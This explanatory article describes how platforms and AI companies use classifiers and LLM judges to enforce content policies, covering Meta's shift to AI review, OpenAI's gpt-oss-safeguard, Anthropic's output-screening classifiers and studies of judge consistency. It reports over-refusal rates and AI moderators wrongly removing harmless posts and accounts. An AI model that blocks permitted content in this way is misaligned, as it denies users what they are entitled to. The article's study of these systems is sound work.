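# Content and usage policies enforced by AI models

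## How AI models came to enforce content rules

Social media platforms and AI companies publish rules about what people may post, request or generate, and software now does much of the enforcement. Some of this software is simple filters, but a growing share is large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can take a written rule and a post and return a decision on whether the post breaks the rule.

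Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described a test in which one of its AI systems examined a website posing as a popular sporting goods store. The system identified the site as a fake from the combination of the store's real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Once a platform lets such a system act alone, the system can flag an advertisement that leads to the shop, check it against the rule on scams, take it down and notify the advertiser, all without human involvement. An employee may review the case later if the advertiser appeals, but often nobody does.

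### Basic terms

The rule on scams is part of a content policy, the written rules on what people may post on a platform or what a model may produce. An AI company also has a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. An enforcement action is whatever the company does when it finds a breach. The most familiar is removing a post, but platforms also rank posts lower in the feed, cut off advertising income and suspend accounts. An AI company can block an answer or close a customer's account.

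The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how online services handle illegal content and enforce their own terms. Its definition of content moderation covers all such measures by platforms, "whether automated or not" (quoted in Wisniak, 2025, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a primer from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law). The act requires platforms to give users reasons for a decision, let them complain about it, and publish figures on their use of automation.

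Companies mostly use two kinds of model to judge content. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples that outputs a score or a label for each item. It might give the sporting goods advertisement a score of 0.93 for "scam", and if the company has set its threshold (the score above which the system acts) at 0.9, the system removes the advertisement. An LLM judge is a large language model asked to decide whether an item meets a stated rule or standard. Giving the model the policy text along with each item is called policy-as-prompt.

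A classifier usually doesn't receive the policy itself. People read the policy and label examples, and the classifier learns from the labels. Wisniak traces many inconsistencies to this extra step. It also slows changes, because a new rule requires new labels and another round of training. The owner of a policy-as-prompt system can edit the text and run it again the same afternoon, though the model's verdicts may not follow the edit.

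Either kind of model can make two kinds of error. A false positive treats permitted content as a violation, as when the model removes an advertisement for an honest discount shop with a clumsy web address. A false negative lets a violation through, such as an advertisement for the fake shop. If a company raises its threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, the model removes fewer honest advertisements but misses more fake ones. Lowering the threshold does the reverse, so the company needs a better model or a clearer rule to reduce both kinds of error at once.

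### Where models enforce rules

AI models have been used to enforce rules on users' posts for longer than on any other material. This use also has the fullest public record, partly because the DSA requires disclosure. AI companies also use models to check their customers' conversations for requests for help with things like fraud or malicious software. These conversations are usually private, and a breach may be evident only from a series of requests that each look harmless.

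The third target is a model's own output. During training, an LLM judge can grade many draft answers against a written standard, and the training process then makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. In testing, a judge counts how often a new model breaks the rules before the company releases it. Once the model is in use, a separate classifier can stop an answer before the user sees it. If a judge is consistently wrong during training, its errors shape the model's behavior for every user, whereas a wrong verdict on a platform removes one person's post or account.

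### From word lists to language models

Platforms first enforced content rules by checking material against lists. A word filter blocks any message that contains a listed string, whatever the message means. In 1996, the internet provider AOL's filter kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Hash matching does a similar job for images and video. The platform stores a short numerical fingerprint, or hash, of each file that people have found to be illegal, and compares the hash of each new upload with the stored ones. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid to find known images of child sexual abuse, also catches copies that somebody has resized or slightly altered. Both methods only repeat decisions that people made earlier, so they can't judge a new insult or a new photograph.

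Trained classifiers learned from thousands or millions of labelled items and could then score material that nobody had labelled. One of the best known was Perspective API, a free service for rating the "toxicity" of comments that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and is now closing. Platforms relied much more on such systems in the spring of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began. That April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the new automation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Six years later, two EFF staff members, York and McSherry (2026), acknowledged in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that it would not be temporary.

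Language models entered content moderation around 2023, when OpenAI promoted GPT-4 as a moderator. Wisniak reports that the company claimed GPT-4 could process a long policy document and cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. Meta said in February 2024 that it had started testing LLMs trained on its Community Standards, the content policy for Facebook and Instagram. It also used them to take posts out of the queue for human review when a model was highly confident that they broke no rule. This was a cautious first use, since a model that can only clear posts may miss a violation but cannot wrongly remove a post.

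Meta was meanwhile losing confidence in its older automation. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* recounts that in January 2025 Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had produced "too many mistakes". The company refocused its automated scanning on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It kept using LLMs, and by May it said they had begun to outperform people in select policy areas, according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2025). In April 2025 Wisniak still called the field "largely experimental and unproven", a description that was fair at the time but soon became outdated.

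### Meta's shift in 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that these vendors include firms such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. The rules would stay the same. Meta's companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), says the company would move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology had consistently done better than the existing systems in all of its tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers.

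Meta's timetable was shorter than "the next few years" suggests. On 25 June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of all human review requests at Meta. For certain types of content, the company wanted AI to handle at least 90% by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources were four people with knowledge of the plans, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Reports differ on when LLMs took over that half. The Chinese summary says 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, before the March announcement.

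The 50% figure covers only cases that Meta would otherwise have sent to a human reviewer. It does not mean that LLMs make half of all Meta's enforcement decisions, because older automation already handled a great many posts that no reviewer ever saw. The cases sent to reviewers presumably include many of the harder ones, which makes the change a bigger step than automating a few more percentage points of spam decisions would be. The 90% goal covers only some kinds of content.

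Meta had been using Google's Gemini for part of its content enforcement and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. According to heise online, the models' training material included past decisions by human reviewers in appeal cases. As the models replace these reviewers, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train later models on.

Meta's later *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covering the first half of the year, credits LLMs with closing "enforcement gaps" on adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. The prevalence of violating material, measured as its share of content views, fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The report's key findings include no figure for how much of the reviewing the models do, so they neither confirm nor contradict the newspaper.

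Under Meta's plan, people still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and monitor performance after launch. They also make what the company calls the most complex and high-impact decisions, though its two March texts describe this role slightly differently. According to the announcement, people "play a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement. According to the companion page, they make the final decision on those appeals. Meta does not promise in either text that a person will decide an appeal over a single deleted post.

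### Other platforms

TikTok automates at least as heavily. In the first quarter of 2026, it removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide, and automated systems detected and took down 178,014,154 of them, or about 97%, according to IT-Online. Global Dating Insights reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, in a count that also included comments, live streams, advertisements and shop listings. That count probably covers only the EU, because its total of about 112 million removals in six months is too low to be worldwide. These percentages are not comparable with Meta's 50% because they cover all removals, not just the cases that used to go to people, and include every kind of automation, such as hash matching and classifiers as well as any LLMs.

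TikTok has also been cutting reviewers. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes layoffs in Singapore and reports of further cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. In August, the company said it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, which affects moderation staff (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). Layoffs alone do not show that a model took over the work, but *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a company moving to "AI-first moderation" while the moderators it dismissed fight the decision.

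### The case for automation and the case against

Volume is the oldest argument for automating moderation, and it is very hard to rebut for a first pass over all content. TikTok's 184 million removals were about 0.5% of what users uploaded, which implies some 37 billion uploads in three months, or around 400 million a day. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take roughly 140,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content each quarter, according to Meta. But platforms had automated the first pass long before LLMs. Meta is now automating work that people were doing, so that step needs a justification other than volume.

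Cost may be one reason Meta uses AI models to enforce its content rules. The Financial Times' sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year and suggested that Meta wants the money for its AI investments. Meta denies that this is the motive and cites quality instead, saying the models made fewer errors than people in internal tests.

Consistency is a better argument in principle. Thousands of contractors in different countries will interpret the same policy sentence differently, and one model working from one text should vary less. Meta adds that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. But a fault in a central system affects everyone at once. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Meta did not blame LLMs for the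 bug, but a single model making most decisions would be vulnerable to the same kind of failure.

Human moderators' work includes watching footage of killings and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a suit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Meta lists repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks it wants AI to take over. That aim is reasonable, but many moderators stop seeing the material because they lose their jobs.

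Critics' first objection is that the models make mistakes. Wisniak argues that accuracy drops sharply when a decision depends on context, as with satire, hate speech, or slurs that a group has reclaimed, and that it also drops in languages with little training text. A model that covers a language may therefore still judge posts in it poorly. Meta staff have complained, according to the Financial Times' sources, that the models block or hide harmless posts, that the rollout is too fast, and that the company lacks adequate measures of how the models perform. Meta rejects the criticism.

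The second complaint is opacity. Wisniak found hardly any public information on which companies use LLMs for moderation, or how reliably the models do it. LLMs ought to help in one respect, because they can write out reasons for a decision, while a classifier produces only a score, which doesn't show users why their post was removed. But written reasons are an improvement only if they match what produced the decision.

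The loss of accountability is harder to measure. A human moderator who makes a mistake answers to a supervisor, and a user who reaches a second person may persuade them to reverse the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's statement in March that people make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account, and with the Financial Times' report that human reviewers usually handle appeals. The three descriptions may be compatible if an automated system rejects most complaints before they reach a person, but Meta has not published figures that would show this.

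## From a written policy to a decision

Companies write content policies for people to read, but enforcement software has to produce a label or a number. Trained classifiers and policy-as-prompt systems do this in different ways. Suppose, for example, that a neighbourhood website bans the sale of prescription medicines, and a user in Leeds posts: "Moving on Saturday. Two sealed inhalers going spare, free to anyone who can collect."

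### Learning a rule from labelled examples

To build a classifier for this ban, the website turns its policy into detailed guidelines, which annotators use to label thousands of old posts as violations or not. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, calls this the industry's long-standing approach.

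According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to infer the rule from what the violating examples share and how they differ from the permitted ones. On the invented website, nearly every violating post would mention both a medicine and a price. A classifier might learn that combination and give the post about free inhalers a low score, which is correct under a ban on sales.

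If the website later extends the ban to giving medicines away, the classifier will keep allowing free offers until engineers retrain it. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data is often impractical, and fresh labels are slow to produce. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe the process at Meta, where policy staff begin by labelling a few hundred examples. Training expert reviewers then takes about two months, and the trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. Getting from the first few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months.

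In return, the company gets a model that is fast and cheap to run. Having many labels also gives some protection against annotator error, because one misreading has little effect among thousands of examples.

### Giving the model the policy text

With policy-as-prompt, the website's policy team changes "sell" to "sell, trade or give away", and the model receives the new sentence with the next post. Liu and colleagues write the model's input, $q$, as three pieces of text joined together:

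$$q = \text{concat}(\text{Instruction};\ \text{Policy};\ \text{Content})$$

The instruction describes the task, for example "decide whether this post breaks the policy below". From $q$ the model produces its reasoning, a label and a probability that the content violates the policy. The system then compares the probability with a threshold, $\tau$:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (violation)} & \text{if } P_\theta(y = 1 \mid q) \ge \tau \\ 0 \text{ (no violation)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

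$\theta$ denotes the model's weights. Engineers test the system on labelled examples and choose $\tau$ according to how many false positives they will accept. The content can include more than the post. Meta's template has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. It also divides the policy into numbered steps, and the model answers true or false to each.

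The team still needs human labels, but now to check the model's decisions. Nobody can tell by reading a prompt whether the model will apply it as intended, so Palla and colleagues suggest comparing the model's decisions with those of experts. They also warn that small changes in wording or layout can alter verdicts, and that companies may start to prefer rules that a model can process easily over rules that suit their users. When a decision is wrong, it may be hard to tell whether the policy's author, the engineer who wrote the prompt or the model's supplier should fix it.

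Models generally apply a policy more accurately when it is more detailed. Palla and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 descriptions that users had typed to request playlists, and average accuracy rose as they added facts and examples to the policy, though not evenly across categories. But policies can be very long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Sending that much text with each of several hundred million posts a day would be expensive, so companies usually use a cheaper model to select the posts that need the full policy.

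### One post through the pipeline

On the invented website, a small classifier first gives the inhaler post a score of 0.22 for "regulated goods". That is far too low to justify removal, but a flag at this stage only leads to a closer look, so the website's operators have set the cut-off at 0.05. They accept low precision (the share of flagged posts that really are violations) in exchange for high recall, which means the filter catches a large share of the real violations.

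The website then sends the post, the instruction and the extended policy to an LLM. The model writes that the policy covers giving medicines away and that inhalers often require a prescription, but that the user hasn't named the drug. It returns "violation" with a probability of 0.82. The website removes posts automatically at 0.95 or above, leaves them up below 0.6, and sends everything in between to a person. A reviewer who knows that asthma inhalers generally need a prescription in Britain removes the post, and the website notifies the user. Had the user named the drug and asked for £10, the model might have returned 0.98, and the website would have removed the post without human review.

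Suppose users write a million posts a day, of which 1,000 break the rule, and the filter sends 30,000 posts to the LLM, including 950 of the violations. The LLM then processes only 3% of the posts, but no later stage can catch the 50 violations the filter missed. If the LLM catches 90% of the violations it receives, the pipeline catches 855 of the 1,000.

OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small classifiers find material on these subjects, and an internal model called Safety Reasoner checks it against a detailed policy. OpenAI sometimes runs this slower check in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait for an answer. Google DeepMind's variant, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), uses two thresholds. A classifier that needs little compute decides the cases with clearly high or low scores, and a larger model handles those in between.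 According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on specialised AI chips that reviews how companies screen traffic, about 8% of traffic goes to the larger model, and the combination does better than the larger model alone.

Escalating doubtful cases to human reviewers depends on the model giving those cases middling probabilities, and reasoning models are bad at this. Once a model has written "this post violates the rule", it will almost certainly produce the matching label, so the probabilities that Liu and colleagues measured clustered near 0 and 1. Few posts would then fall in the band meant for human review, and moving the threshold would change little. Averaging the probability over several chains of reasoning helped slightly. On one task, it helped far more to prompt the model for a first decision, then answers to narrower questions about the post, and then a final decision. With the threshold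 set so that 90% of flags were correct, recall rose from 5% to 59%.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that can read rules in ordinary language but return only a choice and a confidence value. On Bluesky, Jev was right on 86.7% of all posts and on 94.3% of the posts where its confidence was at least 0.8, which made up 72% of the total. A platform could reasonably automate decisions on those posts and send the rest to people. The same cut-off would be unreliable on Reddit, where the model also had to name the community rule that a comment broke, and nearly a third of Jev's confident answers were wrong.

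This pipeline would give people a narrow role even if the model were well calibrated. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also requires deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's broader values. On the invented website, a reviewer uses that judgement only on posts scoring between 0.6 and 0.95.

### Training a model to follow policies

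An ordinary chatbot can act as an LLM judge, but OpenAI and Meta have trained models specifically for the job. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (weights). Anyone can download and modify the models. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of text, such as a user's message or a whole chat, and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The policy could be a gaming forum's rule about discussing cheats or a review site's definition of a fake review.

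The models are public versions of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Safety Reasoner's task was to label content under a given policy, and it scored well when its labels matched the correct judgements of human experts. This trained it to apply whatever policy it received, rather than the one fixed rule that an ordinary classifier learns.

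OpenAI says it can update a policy in Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product under strict rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, however, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power needed to run the service.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on an internal test and two public ones. The public results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low.

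| Model | Correct on every policy (internal test) | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels were right under all of them. The figures in the first column therefore don't mean that Safety Reasoner gets half of its individual decisions wrong. If a model is right with probability $a$ on each of $k$ policies, and its errors are independent, it gets every label right with probability $a^k$. At 90% accuracy per policy, this is 81% for two policies, 66% for four and 48% for seven. OpenAI hasn't published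 the number of policies per item, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the 46.3% figure.

Specialised training raised the larger open model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%, and even the smaller specialised model slightly beat gpt-5-thinking, then OpenAI's main reasoning model. But this was OpenAI's own test, scored against its own labels, and the advantage mostly disappeared on other tests. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, gpt-5-thinking did better than both open safeguard models.

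Meta's experiments show more of what happens during such training. Liu and colleagues began by rewarding a model mainly for matching the expert's final label. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and ended up as bare assertions, since the reasoning earned nothing. They then gave equal weight to four rewards:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

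The length reward favoured explanations whose length fell within a set range. For the rubric reward, another LLM or a human annotator checked the reasoning against criteria drawn from the policy. On one of Meta's real moderation tasks, the two rewards together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, recall from 0.58 to 0.71, and precision from 0.43 to 0.54. The confidence intervals for the two F1 scores overlap, so the true gain could be much smaller. At a precision of 0.54, nearly half of the flagged items were false positives, which is too many for automatic removal.

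The savings in labelled data are more impressive. With a few hundred examples, reinforcement learning often matched or beat conventional training on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on only the 61 examples that it had answered inconsistently over six attempts before training. It reached an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 with the full set of 677. The 0.61 reported above is for the same task and model, so the two experiments must have used different settings and their scores aren't comparable. Meta's policy staff produce about a few hundred labels before reviewer training begins. If the result holds for other rules, a company could retrain after a policy change without waiting months for more labels.

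Part of the gain is in reliability. On another task, reinforcement learning after conventional training raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 72% to 82%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This would still help in moderation, where the system may make only one attempt at each post.

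### Why large sets of labels can still win

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and says that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. The classifier probably has an advantage because no written policy covers every case. The invented ban on giving away medicines, for example, doesn't mention an empty inhaler or a joke about selling one. Experienced reviewers decide such cases, and their labels record those decisions even when nobody has added them to the policy.

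Mazzoni and Failla found that a model applied written rules more accurately when it also saw earlier decisions. They asked Jev to sort sentences under Facebook's hate-speech policy, which the dataset divides into 41 rules. With the rules alone, Jev gave exactly the right answer 29.4% of the time. Adding five similar sentences and the decisions on them raised this to 51.6%. Accuracy on the simpler question of whether a sentence broke any rule rose only from 71.2% to 76.6%, so the past cases mainly helped the model pick the right rule.

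For some models, examples can replace most of the policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.5 did about as well on Bluesky posts when given past decisions (F1 of 0.59) as when given the full policy (0.60). But the examples made each query much longer and nearly tripled the cost.

OpenAI still builds dedicated classifiers. In November 2026, about a year after gpt-oss-safeguard, it released one that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). The company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive, and reviewers would have far fewer false alarms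 to check. Child abuse imagery suits a dedicated classifier because the rule rarely changes and mistakes are very serious. OpenAI's estimate doesn't show that the classifier beats a policy-reading model, though, because gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text.

### Newer models and tests

Several groups have since built small models for moderation, many with 4 to 9 billion parameters. *RePolicy* (2026) compares such systems and separates those with predefined categories, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, from those that accept a user's own policy, such as DynaGuard. A model that accepts a user's policy may still apply it poorly.

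ModerationBench, a test by Majumdar and colleagues, compares models with a moderation system already in use. The researchers themselves labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under Bluesky's policy, including 1,000 chosen at random. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. Gemma 4, an open model that a platform can run on its own machines, reached 0.52 and could process about 49 posts a minute with the full policy.

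Gemini had a much higher F1 score than Bluesky's system, but it also flagged more posts wrongly. About 27 of the random posts (2.7%) broke the rules. Gemini caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged around 15 others. Bluesky's system caught only about three, but everything it flagged was a real violation. Gemini would be the better choice for deciding which posts a person should look at, whereas a platform that removes posts automatically might prefer Bluesky's system. The sample is small, and none of the labellers was a professional moderator. They also had to fill gaps in the policy with rules from Hive, the company whose software Bluesky uses, because Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to human moderators.

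The specialised safety models did worse than the general ones. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model underlying it scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a 2026 model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, more than twelve times the share that broke the rules. It also did worse than its underlying general model. Both safety models were trained to detect dangerous requests to chatbots and harmful answers, so they may be poorly suited to ordinary social media posts.

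*AdaGuard* (2026) reports a better result for a small model. Its 8-billion-parameter system was more accurate than Jev and OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 on a test called AdaptiveSafety, although GPT-5.2 caught more of the violations. On a second test, DynaBench, both did better than AdaGuard. The tests also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5.2 identified exactly the right rules in 82.9% of cases on DynaBench but only 52.7% on AdaptiveSafety. Other benchmarks add difficulty by using long policies. One in *LPG* (2026) gives the model an average of 13.8 policy items per case, and as many as 91. A score from any one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model will perform under a particular platform's rules.

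### Turning written rules into training examples

Anthropic has combined the two designs by using an LLM to write the examples for a conventional classifier. The process described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are allowed and disallowed. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model Claude then generates many requests and answers of each kind, and further processing translates them into other languages and varies their style. The classifiers learn from this synthetic data, along with harmless queries from a contractor that help reduce false positives. One classifier checks what users ask Claude, and another checks what Claude answers.

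When a rule changes, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain without waiting for people to label thousands of real ones. But the training data then depends on how Claude understands the rules. If Claude misread a rule about chemistry homework, the same mistake could appear in thousands of examples, with no conflicting human labels to offset it.

An early prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved version of February 2025 raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 extra refusals), an increase that was not statistically significant. It raised compute costs by 23.7%.

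Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that needs much less compute. The company first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, which was more effective but needed 50% more compute. It then added a first stage, in which a very small classifier called a probe checks for signs of harmful content. The probe uses activations, internal values that Claude already computes as it processes a conversation, so it needs almost no extra compute. Only suspicious conversations go on to the second stage, which uses more compute, so a false alarm from the probe doesn't by itself lead to a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the system, reports that it uses one fortieth of the compute needed to run the combined classifier on everything.

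Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of real use on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the earlier system. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the earlier system's 0.38-point increase in refusals could have been chance, but the new rate is low regardless. A low rate is easier to achieve here because these classifiers mainly look for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about. A system that enforced a rule on harassment or hate speech would meet borderline cases far more often.

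## Whether the model applies the policy as written

The invented website's ban on selling, trading or giving away medicines doesn't make clear whether a parent may ask to borrow an inhaler for the night, but the model still has to return a verdict on such a post. It fills gaps like this from its training, which includes its developer's ideas of what is harmful. The rule implied by its verdicts is its effective policy, which can differ from the written policy without anyone intending it.

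Researchers test whether a model applies a policy as written by changing the policy and comparing the verdicts, because reading the prompt can't show this. If the model does apply it, rewording a rule without changing its meaning should leave every verdict the same, while changing what the rule forbids should change the verdicts on the affected posts and no others. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when one thing, such as the policy's wording, changes.

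### Rewording a policy

Palla and colleagues warned that small changes in wording could alter verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often this happens. They call a judge policy-invariant if its verdicts depend on a policy's meaning and not its wording. Their judges read records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code) and decided whether each agent had behaved safely under a six-point policy. The policy forbade, among other things, helping with illegal activity and sharing a user's data without authorisation.

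One sample clause reads: "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." Suppose an agent booking a delivery gives a customer's mobile number to a courier, and nobody has checked whether the customer agreed. The agent has broken the rule, and would still have broken it if the clause said "is prohibited from" instead of "must not", or if it began with the exception, allowing sharing once somebody has verified the authorisation and forbidding it otherwise. A judge that returns "unsafe" under the original and "safe" under either of these versions is reacting to the wording alone. But the rule is looser if the agent only "should avoid" sharing without a "reasonable indication" of authorisation. Under that version, a change from "unsafe" to "safe" could be correct if the customer had picked that courier from a list.

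An LLM wrote the rewrites, and three people compared each with its original on six points, such as how strict it was and what exceptions it allowed. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people found all six points unchanged, and 97% passed at the first attempt. A lawyer might still find a small difference in meaning in the version that begins with the exception. The original forbids unauthorised sharing without explicitly permitting all authorised sharing, which the rewrite comes close to doing.

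Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. The researchers therefore ran each unchanged prompt three times, measured how often two runs disagreed, and subtracted this noise:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

$P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the share of verdicts that change after rewrite $T$, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that change when the same prompt is rerun. The excess flip rate is the first minus the second. Equivalent rewrites changed about 7.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and about 4.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, but rerunning the same prompts changed 6.8% and 0.7%. The wording itself therefore had more effect on Haiku (3.6 percentage points) than on GPT-5.4-mini (1.1 points, which could be chance).

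The 500 cases came from two public collections, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all of them, and the other models judged smaller samples. Four of the five judges are cheap models of the kind companies use for bulk work, and the fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, is a large model. The middle three columns give excess flip rates for the equivalent rewrites. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, on 200 cases per judge.

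| Judge | Cases | Rerun noise | Sentence structure changed | Synonyms used | Exception moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

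Changing a policy's sentence structure but not its meaning flipped 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts above the noise. That is higher than the headline maximum of 9.1%, which is DeepSeek's result when the exception moved to the front. Gemini also often failed to return a readable verdict after a rewrite, and counting each such failure as a flip would raise its average excess over the noise from 7.6% to 26.6%.

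When the researchers added irrelevant text to the policy (a version number and review notes), GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts, compared with 6.8% when they reran it with the policy unchanged. Across the judges, most of the verdicts that changed with the added text went from "safe" to "unsafe", perhaps because the text made the policy look stricter.

Replacing the strict policy with the lenient one had a much larger effect. The strict text used words such as "any" and "no exceptions", while the lenient text covered the same six subjects with phrases such as "clearly and significantly". The four cheaper judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. Across all five judges, 516 verdicts changed, all but one from "unsafe" to "safe", which is the correct direction. The judges clearly take the policy into account. But both texts also included instructions on which way to lean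 in doubtful cases, so the test partly measures whether a model can follow a plain instruction to be lenient.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but their figures don't support this for large changes. The lenient policy changed nearly eight times as many of DeepSeek's verdicts as the worst rewording did, and more than three times as many of Gemini's. The conclusion holds better for small changes. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" gave Haiku an excess flip rate of 4.9%, less than the 6.4% for moving an exception. A policy team that softened one verb and reordered a paragraph in the same edit would struggle to tell which had changed the verdicts.

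GPT-5.6-sol did better than the cheaper judges. Equivalent rewrites of the policy changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did, and all its changes under the lenient policy were in the right direction. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its flips came from equivalent rewrites on clear cases, where a change is never justified. But this figure seems to include ordinary noise. In samples of this size, about two thirds of the cases that people had sorted into clear and ambiguous were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. About 40% of random flips would therefore fall into this group.

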